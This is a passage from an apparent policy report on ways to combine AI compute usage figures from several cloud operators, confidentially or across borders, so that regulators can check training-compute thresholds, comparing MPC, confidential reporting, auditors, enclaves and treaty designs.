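| Estonian VAT (prototype) | 80,000 companies, if adopted | Buyer and seller both report each invoice | Choosing companies to investigate |
| US student aid (pilot) | Two federal databases | They were existing official records | Public statistics |
| Compute threshold (proposed) | Five to ten operators | Audits and penalties | Finding out whether legal duties may apply |

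The VAT prototype comes closest, because its result could have led to an investigation of a particular company. But it could rely on buyers to expose hidden sales because they want to claim the tax back, whereas a developer has no such reason to expose an operator's low figure.

Each operator's data also affects the total far more than each Boston company's did. Operator A supplies 29% of the developer's compute, whereas each of the 114 Boston companies would have supplied less than 1% of the data if they had all been the same size. The semi-honest security that satisfied the Danish and Estonian hosts would therefore be a poor choice here.

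Aggregating compute usage avoids most of the performance problems. The Estonian servers ran for 16 days because they had to sort and join millions of records, whereas a query about one developer involves five numbers.

The Danish choice of hosts is worth copying because Danisco and the growers had opposing interests and so were unlikely to pool their shares. The Estonian trade association had one administrator for three servers, which shows that separate company names don't guarantee separate control. A compute regulator should check that no one person controls the machines, backups or passwords of more than one host.

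It should also allow a year or more for legal preparation. A law could shorten this by requiring operators to take part and by naming the hosts in advance. But a government that can compel reports may collect them in readable form, as Massachusetts shows, so the law would also have to require operators to split their figures before sending them.

Hidden mistakes would be at least as dangerous as in Estonia. If E enters its 90 units as 9,000 because it counts in units of 10^21 FLOP instead of 10^23, a range check based on the number of chips E owns would probably reject the figure. But if A counts in units of 10^25 and enters 3 instead of 310, the figure passes any range check, the total falls to 753, and the regulator is told "not over". Bogdanov and colleagues recommend publishing some harmless intermediate totals to expose such errors. With so few operators, even those totals could reveal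 too much, so it would be safer for each operator to have a second person recalculate its figure before submission. The servers should also keep the shares until the deadline for corrections.

In the student-aid pilot, the Georgetown team recalculated figures that the department had already published, so it could tell whether the system worked. A similar check would be a good first test for a compute regulator, which could compare the total calculated from operators' figures with one that a developer had agreed to disclose. A large difference would reveal problems with units, resellers or missing accounts before any legal duty depended on the result.

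## Whether confidential reporting to a regulator would do

A regulator could total a developer's usage without the cryptography. If the law required operators to report their customers' usage, A to E would each report the developer's usage, and an official could add 310, 270, 240, 150 and 90 and see that the developer had passed 1,000 units.

Governments already keep much larger collections of business secrets than a compute scheme would need. Tax authorities know companies' profits, and bank supervisors know which loans have gone bad. Since 2012, US hedge fund managers have sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidential reports on their funds' borrowing and investments, so that officials can spot risks building up across the industry. About 335,000 banks and other businesses report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that fights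 money laundering, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the year to September 2025, they filed 4.8 million reports about suspicious activity and 21.5 million about large cash transactions. A compute scheme would have five to ten reporting companies and perhaps a few dozen customers large enough to matter.

Readable figures are also much easier to correct. If A used the wrong unit and entered 3 instead of 310, an official reading its report would notice that a huge cloud company had apparently sold the developer almost nothing, and would phone A. The official could also spot that C and D had both reported the same 150 units, or that one of D's customers shared an address with the developer. A deliberate lie is harder to spot, because 240 looks as plausible as 310 even when an official can read it. But the regulator can compare the figures with each operator's chips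 to decide whom to audit first.

The usage figures may not stay hidden from the regulator for long. When a protocol outputs "over", the regulator has to find out whether a single model passed the threshold, and it will probably ask the operators for their records. The lasting benefit of hiding the figures therefore goes to customers under the threshold, and a reporting scheme could leave most of them out.

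### Half-yearly reports on each customer

Avellar and Grunewald offer the most concrete version of plain reporting, which they call compute provisioning audits. It has four steps:

1. The operator gathers its billing records and the logs that show which chips each customer had. It adds readings of utilisation or power if it has them.
2. It calculates each job's FLOP. If it can't measure utilisation, it assumes a standard value or works backwards from the power readings.
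3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends a list of customers and their FLOP totals to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or to an auditor that the Bureau has accredited.

Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits for export control. The US might, for example, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limits how much computing it sells to customers outside the US. Avellar and Grunewald would confine the reports to heavy users in high-risk countries, whereas the legal thresholds for AI models also apply to American and European developers. Covering those developers would require a new law but could use the same technique.

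They rate the audits as moderately effective, the same rating they give to customer checks, but this is their own judgement and hasn't been tested. They warn that the Bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. The accreditation system for auditors doesn't exist yet.

Reports every six months could also arrive too late. A developer could start training in January, finish in April and release the model before the July report. Heim and Egan (2023) suggest in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that operators track chip-hours continuously and set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. That works for a developer with one supplier. But in the five-operator example, the first warning would come at 500 units and even A never exceeds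 310, so the warnings would have to start much lower.

The cost of reporting seems manageable. Training with 10^26 operations would have cost at least $350 million at the cloud prices of late 2023, so very few customers come close to that scale. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that banks and other financial companies in the US and Canada spent $56.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but those companies have to check every customer.

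### What banks tell each other

Avellar and Grunewald use section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as the model for the platform on which cloud companies would share information about customers. Section 314(b) lets financial institutions tell one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism and protects them from liability for doing so.

*Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the detailed conditions. An institution must notify FinCEN every year that it intends to share information, take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has done the same, and keep what it receives secure. It may use the information only to identify and report these crimes, to decide whether to deal with a customer, or to comply with the anti-laundering rules. An institution that breaks the conditions loses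 its legal protection.

Sharing under section 314(b) is voluntary and plays a small part in the system. FinCEN counts about 7,200 registered institutions, and about 1,690 of them mentioned it in a suspicious activity report that year. They filed about 65,480 such reports, 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports, though this leaves out cases where sharing cleared a customer of suspicion.

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury tried to encourage wider use by announcing guidance that sharing may cover suspected fraud. The law firm McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that institutions can now be confident that they may share information in real time, and about people who aren't the recipient's customers. They still may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen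 says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, who points out that no court has tested the legal protection.

Compute is a poor fit for this model. Renting from five operators is normal, so an honest operator would usually have no suspicion to share. An operator that told its rivals about the developer's 310 units would also be telling them about one of its best customers, whereas a bank that warns another about a suspected money launderer is describing a customer that neither wants.

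Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection to limit what operators learn, though they don't design a protocol. Each operator would see only whether a customer close to the threshold also used a lot of computing elsewhere. Operators would still learn something about their rivals' business, and the method would miss the developer in the example, which isn't close to the threshold at any single operator.

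Section 314(a) of the same act is a better model for a query about one developer. Law enforcement agencies send FinCEN the names of suspects, and institutions must search their accounts and report any matches. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive replies from a network of 13,887 institutions. Each institution learns the names but not the other institutions' answers. A compute regulator could use the same arrangement and ask for a usage figure along with the match.

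### When the regulator is the weak point

If operators report only to the regulator, rivals don't see one another's figures unless the reports are stolen or leaked. Financial regulators have had both happen to confidential information. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' results before publication. According to the SEC, traders made at least $4.1 million from this information. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had got into its email, including sensitive messages about banks' financial condition. A senior adviser at FinCEN passed banks' suspicious activity reports to a journalist, and in 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

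Wide access makes such leaks more likely. Officials at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the reports that FinCEN receives, including bank reports that are secret from the public. They ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal 2025, and federal agencies with a direct connection ran another 61.38 million.

MPC has a real but fairly small security advantage over a carefully run regulator's office. With MPC, a thief who broke into the regulator would find only yes-or-no answers. With confidential reporting, a thief could steal the figures and sell them to anyone, even if the regulator kept them from rivals. But five numbers per developer don't need a searchable national database. Two or three officials could add them up on a computer with no internet connection and then delete them, while the operators kept the underlying records for any audit. The developer also has all five invoices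 on its own systems, which may be no harder to break into than the regulator's.

Disclosure laws are a smaller problem. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records but exempts confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that companies don't have to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm for this exemption to apply. Congress has exempted the hedge fund reports from the act altogether and could do the same for compute reports. However, neither exemption lets an agency withhold records from Congress, and a committee that obtained the figures could publish them. With secure aggregation, the regulator would have no individual operator's figures to hand over.

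The government may also have a commercial interest in the figures. In 2022, the US Defense Department signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An official who knew how much capacity each company had left to sell could bargain harder over the next contract. In some countries, the state owns part of an operator and competes with the other operators.

A law can forbid the regulator to share figures with the officials who buy computing. That should prevent casual misuse, but it won't reassure an operator that expects the government to ignore its own rules. Such an operator needs its figures hidden from the regulator as well as from rivals, and this need is the best argument for MPC within a single country. MPC can't stop such a government from demanding the operators' own records, but the government would have to make that demand openly, or at least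 separately, instead of opening a file it already had.

### Competition law and the Constitution

Competition law mainly concerns what rivals learn about each other, so one-way reports to a regulator largely avoid the problem. Heim and Egan make this point about a related proposal for operators to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region of the world.

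The competition risk arises when information flows back to the operators. US competition authorities used to tell health-care companies that they would normally not challenge a survey of prices or costs if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic had at least five contributors, none with a weight above 25%. Operator A, with 29% of the developer's compute, would have exceeded that last limit. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, and the Justice Department called it too permissive about information sharing. A regulator should therefore not send totals back to the operators, whether it gets them from plain reports or from MPC. Under that rule, competition law gives no reason to hide the figures from the regulator.

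Constitutional law could be a bigger obstacle in the US, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. But in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) expects courts to find that the amendment generally doesn't protect records of how much compute a customer bought. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that it generally doesn't protect information that people hand over to a company for its ordinary business, such as the phone numbers they dial.

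The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts usually let it demand plain commercial facts if they are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to supply. Lu thinks the time of a training run and the amount of compute it used would qualify. There is also a precedent from 1974, when the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions.

Lu sees more difficulty when operators have to do more than count. A draft Commerce Department rule of January 2024 covered foreign customers' large models that could help with malicious hacking, and whether a model could do so is partly a matter of opinion. If a law made operators search customers' data, courts might treat them as government agents, who normally need a warrant. Companies have to report any images of child abuse they find, but several appeals courts have held that they search as private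 parties because no law makes them look. Many cloud customers also encrypt their data so that the operator can't read it. Lu argues that forcing an operator to build a way around that encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

FLOP totals require none of this, so the Constitution doesn't seem to require hiding them from the regulator. Lu recommends privacy-preserving technology, but chiefly to check compliance without opening customers' data. Lu acknowledges that requiring narrower information makes the law safer from constitutional challenge but leaves the regulator knowing less, and a FLOP total doesn't measure what the model can do.

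Inspections need more care than reports. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police read hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral official first. A law that sent auditors into data centers would probably have to give operators that chance. This would also apply if operators used MPC, which needs audits too.

### An auditor in between

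An independent auditor could receive the readable figures and tell the regulator only "over" or "not over", so the regulator would learn as little as it would from MPC. The auditor would be the trusted party that MPC imitates, but it could also phone A about a strange number. However, it would hold every operator's figures, which a hacker could steal or a court could order it to hand over.

An auditor also needs a reason to be honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories there at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. A compute scheme could copy this by charging operators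 a levy and letting a public body assign the auditors. That body would have to check the big accounting firms closely for conflicts of interest, because several have partnerships with the cloud companies they would be auditing.

### A sealed chip in place of the auditor

A secure enclave, the sealed part of a chip that confidential computing relies on, could also do the auditor's job. The operators would agree on a short program that adds their five figures, compares the sum with 1,000 and outputs one bit. Once the enclave has loaded the program, the processor signs an attestation, a statement that contains a fingerprint of the code. Each operator checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program and then encrypts its figure so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave sends the answer to the regulator and erases the rest.

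OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, piloted a similar arrangement with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which aimed to let the institute test a company's secret model with secret questions. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test using made-up data, both organisations read and approved the code, and an enclave on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud ran it.

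With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations can agree on a program and run it on material that neither shows the other. It did not test attestation, and Trask and colleagues don't report trying to attack the system. Participants also had to handle a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign of security like the padlock in a web browser.

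A program that adds five numbers would be much shorter and would not need an AI chip. Five rivals and their lawyers would surely need more than half an hour to approve it the first time, but they could reuse it every quarter.

Trask and colleagues now look too optimistic in saying that any of the parties, or an outside company, could host the enclave without the others having to trust the host. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including the type of AMD enclave in the pilot. The attacker needs less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server's memory. Anyone who runs a data center has that access, so an enclave for compute figures shouldn't be on the premises of an operator or the regulator. An enclave, like MPC, also doesn't stop operators from submitting false figures.

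### Asking for fewer figures

Plain reporting is less intrusive if operators report only customers whose usage exceeds a trigger. A trigger of 100 units would be about 7 million hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, or $14 million at $2 an hour, so almost every company that rents AI chips would fall below it.

In the example, the regulator would receive figures of 310, 270, 240 and 150 from A to D, a total of 970. E would report nothing for this developer, so its figure can't be more than 100, and the full total must be between 970 and 1,070. The regulator could then ask E for its figure to find out whether the total is over the threshold. A screening protocol with the same floor would have returned only "not over".

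The trigger has to be lower if there are more operators. Six operators that report nothing could together hide up to 600 units with a trigger of 100, but only 120 with a trigger of 20.

The regulator could also rely on developers to collect the evidence. Erben and colleagues point out that the EU would have trouble forcing operators to report, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. They suggest that the EU instead encourage developers to ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would be voluntary, and the cloud companies could refuse to provide the data.

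This reveals nothing to rivals, because the developer already has every operator's invoices. If each operator signed its statement, the developer couldn't alter the figures. The regulator could also compare the total with the developer's own estimate from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two such estimates as evidence of a breach.

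However, the developer chooses which operators to ask. If it leaves out E, the remaining statements are all genuine but add up to only 970. Signed statements can therefore prove that a developer is over the threshold but not that it is under it, which is what most developers will want to prove. The regulator could close this gap by asking every operator whether the developer is a customer, without asking for a usage figure.

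### How the options compare

For one country with a handful of operators, confidential reports of compute usage above a low threshold look like the best place to start. Only the regulator receives them, and someone can notice a mistake. MPC is worth the extra trouble mainly if operators distrust the government that would receive their reports, or if that distrust would otherwise stop the law from passing.

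| Option | What the regulator learns | What rivals learn | Resistance to false figures | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on every customer | Each customer's usage at each operator | Nothing, unless there is a leak | Fair: officials can question and audit any figure | Low | Billing data exist; needs a law |
| Reports above a trigger | The same, for large customers only | Nothing, unless there is a leak | Fair, but an operator could falsely place a customer below the trigger | Lowest | Billing data exist; needs a law |
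| Sharing between operators, as under section 314(b) | Whatever operators choose to report | Who each other's customers are, and perhaps their usage | Weak: operators can stay silent | Low | Banks use it; operators would need legal protection |
| Independent auditor | Yes or no | Nothing, unless there is a leak | Fair, if operators don't choose or pay the auditor | Moderate | No accredited auditors yet |
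| Secure enclave | Yes or no | Nothing, unless someone breaks the enclave | Weak without separate audits | Moderate | One pilot with stand-in data for another purpose |
| Statements that the developer collects | Usage at the operators the developer names | Nothing | Weak: the developer can leave one out | Low | Could start now if operators agree |
| MPC | Yes or no | Nothing, unless the servers collude | Weak without separate audits | Highest, mainly for legal work and coordination | In use for other data, but not for compute |

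## Aggregation across national borders

A regulator can require operators in its own country to report, either in readable form or in shares, but it usually has no such power over operators abroad. Suppose A, B and C are in state X and supplied the developer with 820 units, while D and E are in state Y and supplied 240. Both national totals are below the threshold of 1,000, so neither regulator would discover that the developer had passed it. Confidential reporting can't fix this unless one government gives its operators' figures to the other, or both trust the same official with them.

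### How much a national total misses

The estimate by Erben and colleagues that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe probably understates the EU's problem. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States alone had about 75% of the AI supercomputing performance in their dataset in March 2025, and China about 15%. The EU had less than 5%, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, compared with 850,000 in the US. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

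Newer estimates are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

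The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers trained them. A compute total from operators inside the EU could therefore be zero for a model far above the threshold. A total from US operators would include much more of the compute, at least for American developers.

A national total of compute usage can be misleading when developers also use data centers abroad, as Chinese companies do. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute was in foreign data centers and another 22% was on smuggled chips, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. Alibaba and ByteDance train their newest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, TechSpot reports, and ByteDance has rented Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a Malaysian company (Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions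 to buy Nvidia chips* (2026)). Operators in China have no records of this overseas work, and Malaysian operators have records only of the part they host. In August 2026, a US agency was still trying to map these rentals, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

The new US export rule may reduce the foreign share, since existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop supplying. Smuggled chips would remain a problem for any joint count, because an operator that reported their use would risk exposing how it got them.

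### Laws that affect the figures

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over customer records, wherever the companies store them. If D is the European subsidiary of an American company, a US court order could reach its billing records, whatever protocol D uses. The act serves criminal investigations, so a regulator couldn't use it to collect figures every quarter. It is unclear whether the act would cover a server that only adds up shares for five operators, because it covers computing services only if they are offered to the public.

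Congress may extend US control over foreign operators through the Remote Access Security Act. According to a second analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), new rules under the act would require operators to check that their buyers and end users are either unrestricted or licensed. The Commerce Department could penalise companies based abroad that failed to comply. The department would learn more about foreign operators' customers, but still not each customer's total compute usage.

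China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Whether a foreign AI regulator counts as such a body is open to interpretation. Companies also need a security assessment before they export "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Since March 2024 they have been allowed to assume that data isn't important unless officials have notified them or publicly announced that it is, but officials could easily put a leading developer's compute usage in this category. Chinese security agencies can also demand the data themselves, so a protocol might hide a Chinese operator's figures from its rivals but not from its own government.

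The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, so it covers the names of beneficial owners that operators might use for matching but not a company's FLOP total. The Trade Secrets Directive protects usage figures that a company keeps secret. It allows European laws to require disclosure to the authorities but makes no such allowance for foreign laws. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with European law. D could therefore receive an American order to disclose its records while European law required it to resist.

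None of these laws makes clear whether a secret share is to be treated like the figure it was made from. A single share reveals nothing about the figure, but a recipient who obtained the other shares could reconstruct it.

In 2021 guidance, European data-protection authorities treat sending split personal data to companies in different countries as a transfer, but allow it under certain conditions. Among other conditions, the protocol must withstand participants who actively cheat, and there must be no evidence that the governments concerned work together to combine the shares. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people in it. The operator of a server that holds one share could make the same argument, although the case didn't involve MPC.

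American rules on encrypted data are inconsistent too. Under the export regulations, sending technical information abroad with strong end-to-end encryption doesn't count as an export, provided the sender doesn't intentionally store it in China, Russia or certain other countries. But a 2025 Justice Department rule restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries even if the data is encrypted. Neither rule covers compute figures. A treaty that set up a joint count should state that shares and ciphertexts may cross the border for this purpose.

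### One protocol or two national totals

In the simplest design, all five operators join one protocol. Each state runs a server, and every operator sends one share of its figure to each server. The servers then compare the total with the threshold of 1,000. The governments learn only that the developer is over the threshold.

Alternatively, each state can first add up its own operators' figures. X gets 820 and Y gets 240. Y subtracts its total from the threshold, which leaves 760. The two states then only have to find out whether 820 is greater than 760, which is an instance of the millionaires' problem.

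| | One protocol for all operators | Two national totals |
|---|---|---|
| What X learns | "Over" | Its own 820, and that Y's total is more than 180 |
| What Y learns | "Over" | Its own 240, and that X's total is more than 760 |
| What an exact total of 1,060 would reveal | The sum of all five figures | Each state's total to the other |
| Who can enter a false figure | Any operator | Any operator or either government |
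| What crosses the border | Shares of every figure | Messages about two totals |

The first design hides more only if the governments don't also collect their own operators' figures. X can order A, B and C to report to it, and would then know 820 under either design.

With only two states, releasing the exact sum of their national totals would reveal each state's total to the other. X would subtract its own 820 and learn that Y's operators had supplied 240. If D then learned Y's total, it could subtract its own 150 and find E's 90. A yes-or-no answer prevents this, but only if neither state can repeat the comparison with invented totals. Otherwise, X could find any total for Y of up to 1,000 units in ten attempts. Adding a third state would help, because an exact sum would then give X only the combined total of the other two.

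The second design also makes lying easier for a government. X could change the answer by entering 760 instead of 820, a cut of only 7%, without telling A, B or C. Y would have to cut its total by 25%. In the first design, a government would need an operator to enter the false figure.

Commitments can remove much of this difference. If A, B and C each published a signed commitment to its figure, X would have to prove that the number it enters matches their sum. X could still order an operator to sign a false commitment, but more people would have to know about the lie.

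Rival states may also have a reason to exaggerate. Even if the developer had rented nothing in Y, Y could enter 240 and make X investigate one of X's own companies. A range proof wouldn't catch this, since Y's operators have enough chips to supply 240 units.

The two-level design has a legal advantage because companies report only to their own government. The governments can exchange messages under a treaty, and no operator has to decide whether a share counts as exported data. With commitments and a ban on repeated queries, this design seems more realistic for states that don't trust each other. Close allies could instead use a single protocol that hides national totals from both governments.

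### The satellite precedent

The nearest technical precedent is research on satellite collisions, such as the one in 2009 between a working American communications satellite and a dead Russian one. Operators know their own satellites' orbits better than outsiders can measure them, but often want to keep them secret. Researchers have therefore designed protocols that calculate the risk of a collision without revealing either orbit.

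*Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) describes an early version for two operators. Each operator enters its satellite's position, the uncertainty in that position, and the satellite's velocity and size. The protocol treats the satellites as spheres moving in straight lines for a short time and calculates the probability that they will collide. It combines garbled circuits with computation on shared bits. Its designers didn't consider semi-honest security sufficient for satellite operators, and it wouldn't be sufficient for rival governments either.

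Two newer designs use homomorphic encryption. In *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (2025), three parties estimate the collision probability from random samples of where the satellites might be, which avoids a difficult integral. *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (2025) gives each pair of operators a joint key that only those two can use together, so if one operator fails, the other pairs can continue. Two states comparing compute totals could share a key in the same way.

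Long computing times are a major obstacle for this kind of encryption, and most versions with a shared key can't handle the fractions in a collision calculation. But compute totals are whole numbers, and the states need only one addition and one comparison. Waiting for messages should add less than a second, even between continents.

Satellite operators have a strong reason to be honest, since reporting a false position could lead to the loss of a satellite. Radar can also expose a large error. A state that wants to hide a training run has the opposite incentive, and nobody can observe FLOP from a distance. In practice, many commercial satellite operators have preferred to send their orbital data in confidence to a trusted intermediary, the Space Data Association, which several of them founded in 2009.

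### Totals in proposals for international agreements

A cross-border total matters for an international limit on AI training when one training run can use data centers in several countries. If each run had to stay inside one state, inspectors could check each state separately. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large run. Seven such sites with H100s could perform about 1,080 units in 90 days at 40% utilisation, although each would contribute only 154.

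Scher and Thiergart propose a physical limit that would make it harder to train one model in several countries at once. Chips could work in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and an outside link that is too slow for training updates but can carry the text a finished model produces. This would reduce the need to add up work that runs at the same time in different countries, but a developer could still train a model in one country, then move it to another and continue there.

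Their other methods are meant to make each state's records credible. Inspectors would count chips and install cameras, and a trusted data center would repeat some of the declared work to check that the results matched. Both states would have to believe that this data center couldn't leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about sealed enclosures with a monitoring processor. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

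*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Operators' billing records are available now, but nobody combines them across operators. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant FLOP meters inside chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but anyone who controls its firmware can access them, so they are poor evidence against a government.

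Ansari also reviews several treaty proposals that differ in how much they would need a joint total. One would build FLOP limits into chips and register the chips' owners. It would mainly need secure chips and an accurate count, but also a joint total if a developer could use several states' chips for one model. Another would pair national compute rules with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency would need figures from several states for any developer that rents abroad.

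Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Until such hardware is widespread, a cross-border total would depend on inspectors. They could count a state's chips without learning which customers use them, so the protocol would still protect that information.

### Software, hardware and keys that rivals would accept

Neither state should have to run the other's software. The two can agree on a public specification and write their own programs, since the servers only need to exchange messages in the same format. Each server should also contribute its own random numbers to every mask, so the mask stays secret if either source of randomness is sound.

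Rival states have good reason to distrust each other's encryption. In 2014, the US standards institute NIST dropped a random-number generator after reports that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. China has its own encryption standards. Rival states could encrypt each message twice, once with each country's method, using independent keys so that an eavesdropper would have to break both.

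A supplier from a neutral country isn't necessarily safe. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Secure enclaves have a similar problem, because American companies make most of them. Each state would do better to choose its own server and use a protocol that stays secure even if the other server is malicious.

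Nuclear verification offers a model for equipment that both sides have to use, such as a device that reads chip meters. Britain and Norway jointly built a detector that measures radiation from a warhead and shows only a red or green light, so inspectors can check the warhead without learning its design. Rival states could build several copies of a meter reader, use one chosen at random and let the other side take another apart.

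For two rival states, the safest arrangement is to require both governments' keys for decryption. If a neutral body held a third key and any two were enough, one state could read the other's figures with that body's help. It is safer for the neutral body to receive both shares of the answer and announce "over" or "not over" to both states at once, so that neither can learn the result first and leave the other without it.

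### If a state withdraws

Requiring both governments to take part also means that either can stop the count. If Y's server stops responding halfway through, X learns nothing about Y's operators but gets no result. The cause could be a cut cable, a cyberattack or an attempt to hide a training run. The treaty should set a deadline for a second attempt and give X the right to an inspection if that fails too.

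A state could also leave the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, then tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Three months would be too short for a compute agreement, because a full training run typically takes two to six months. With a year's notice, a run that began before the announcement would probably finish while inspectors still had access. The departing state should also have to take part in a final count covering that year. If it refused, the other state would have only its own total and what inspectors had already seen.
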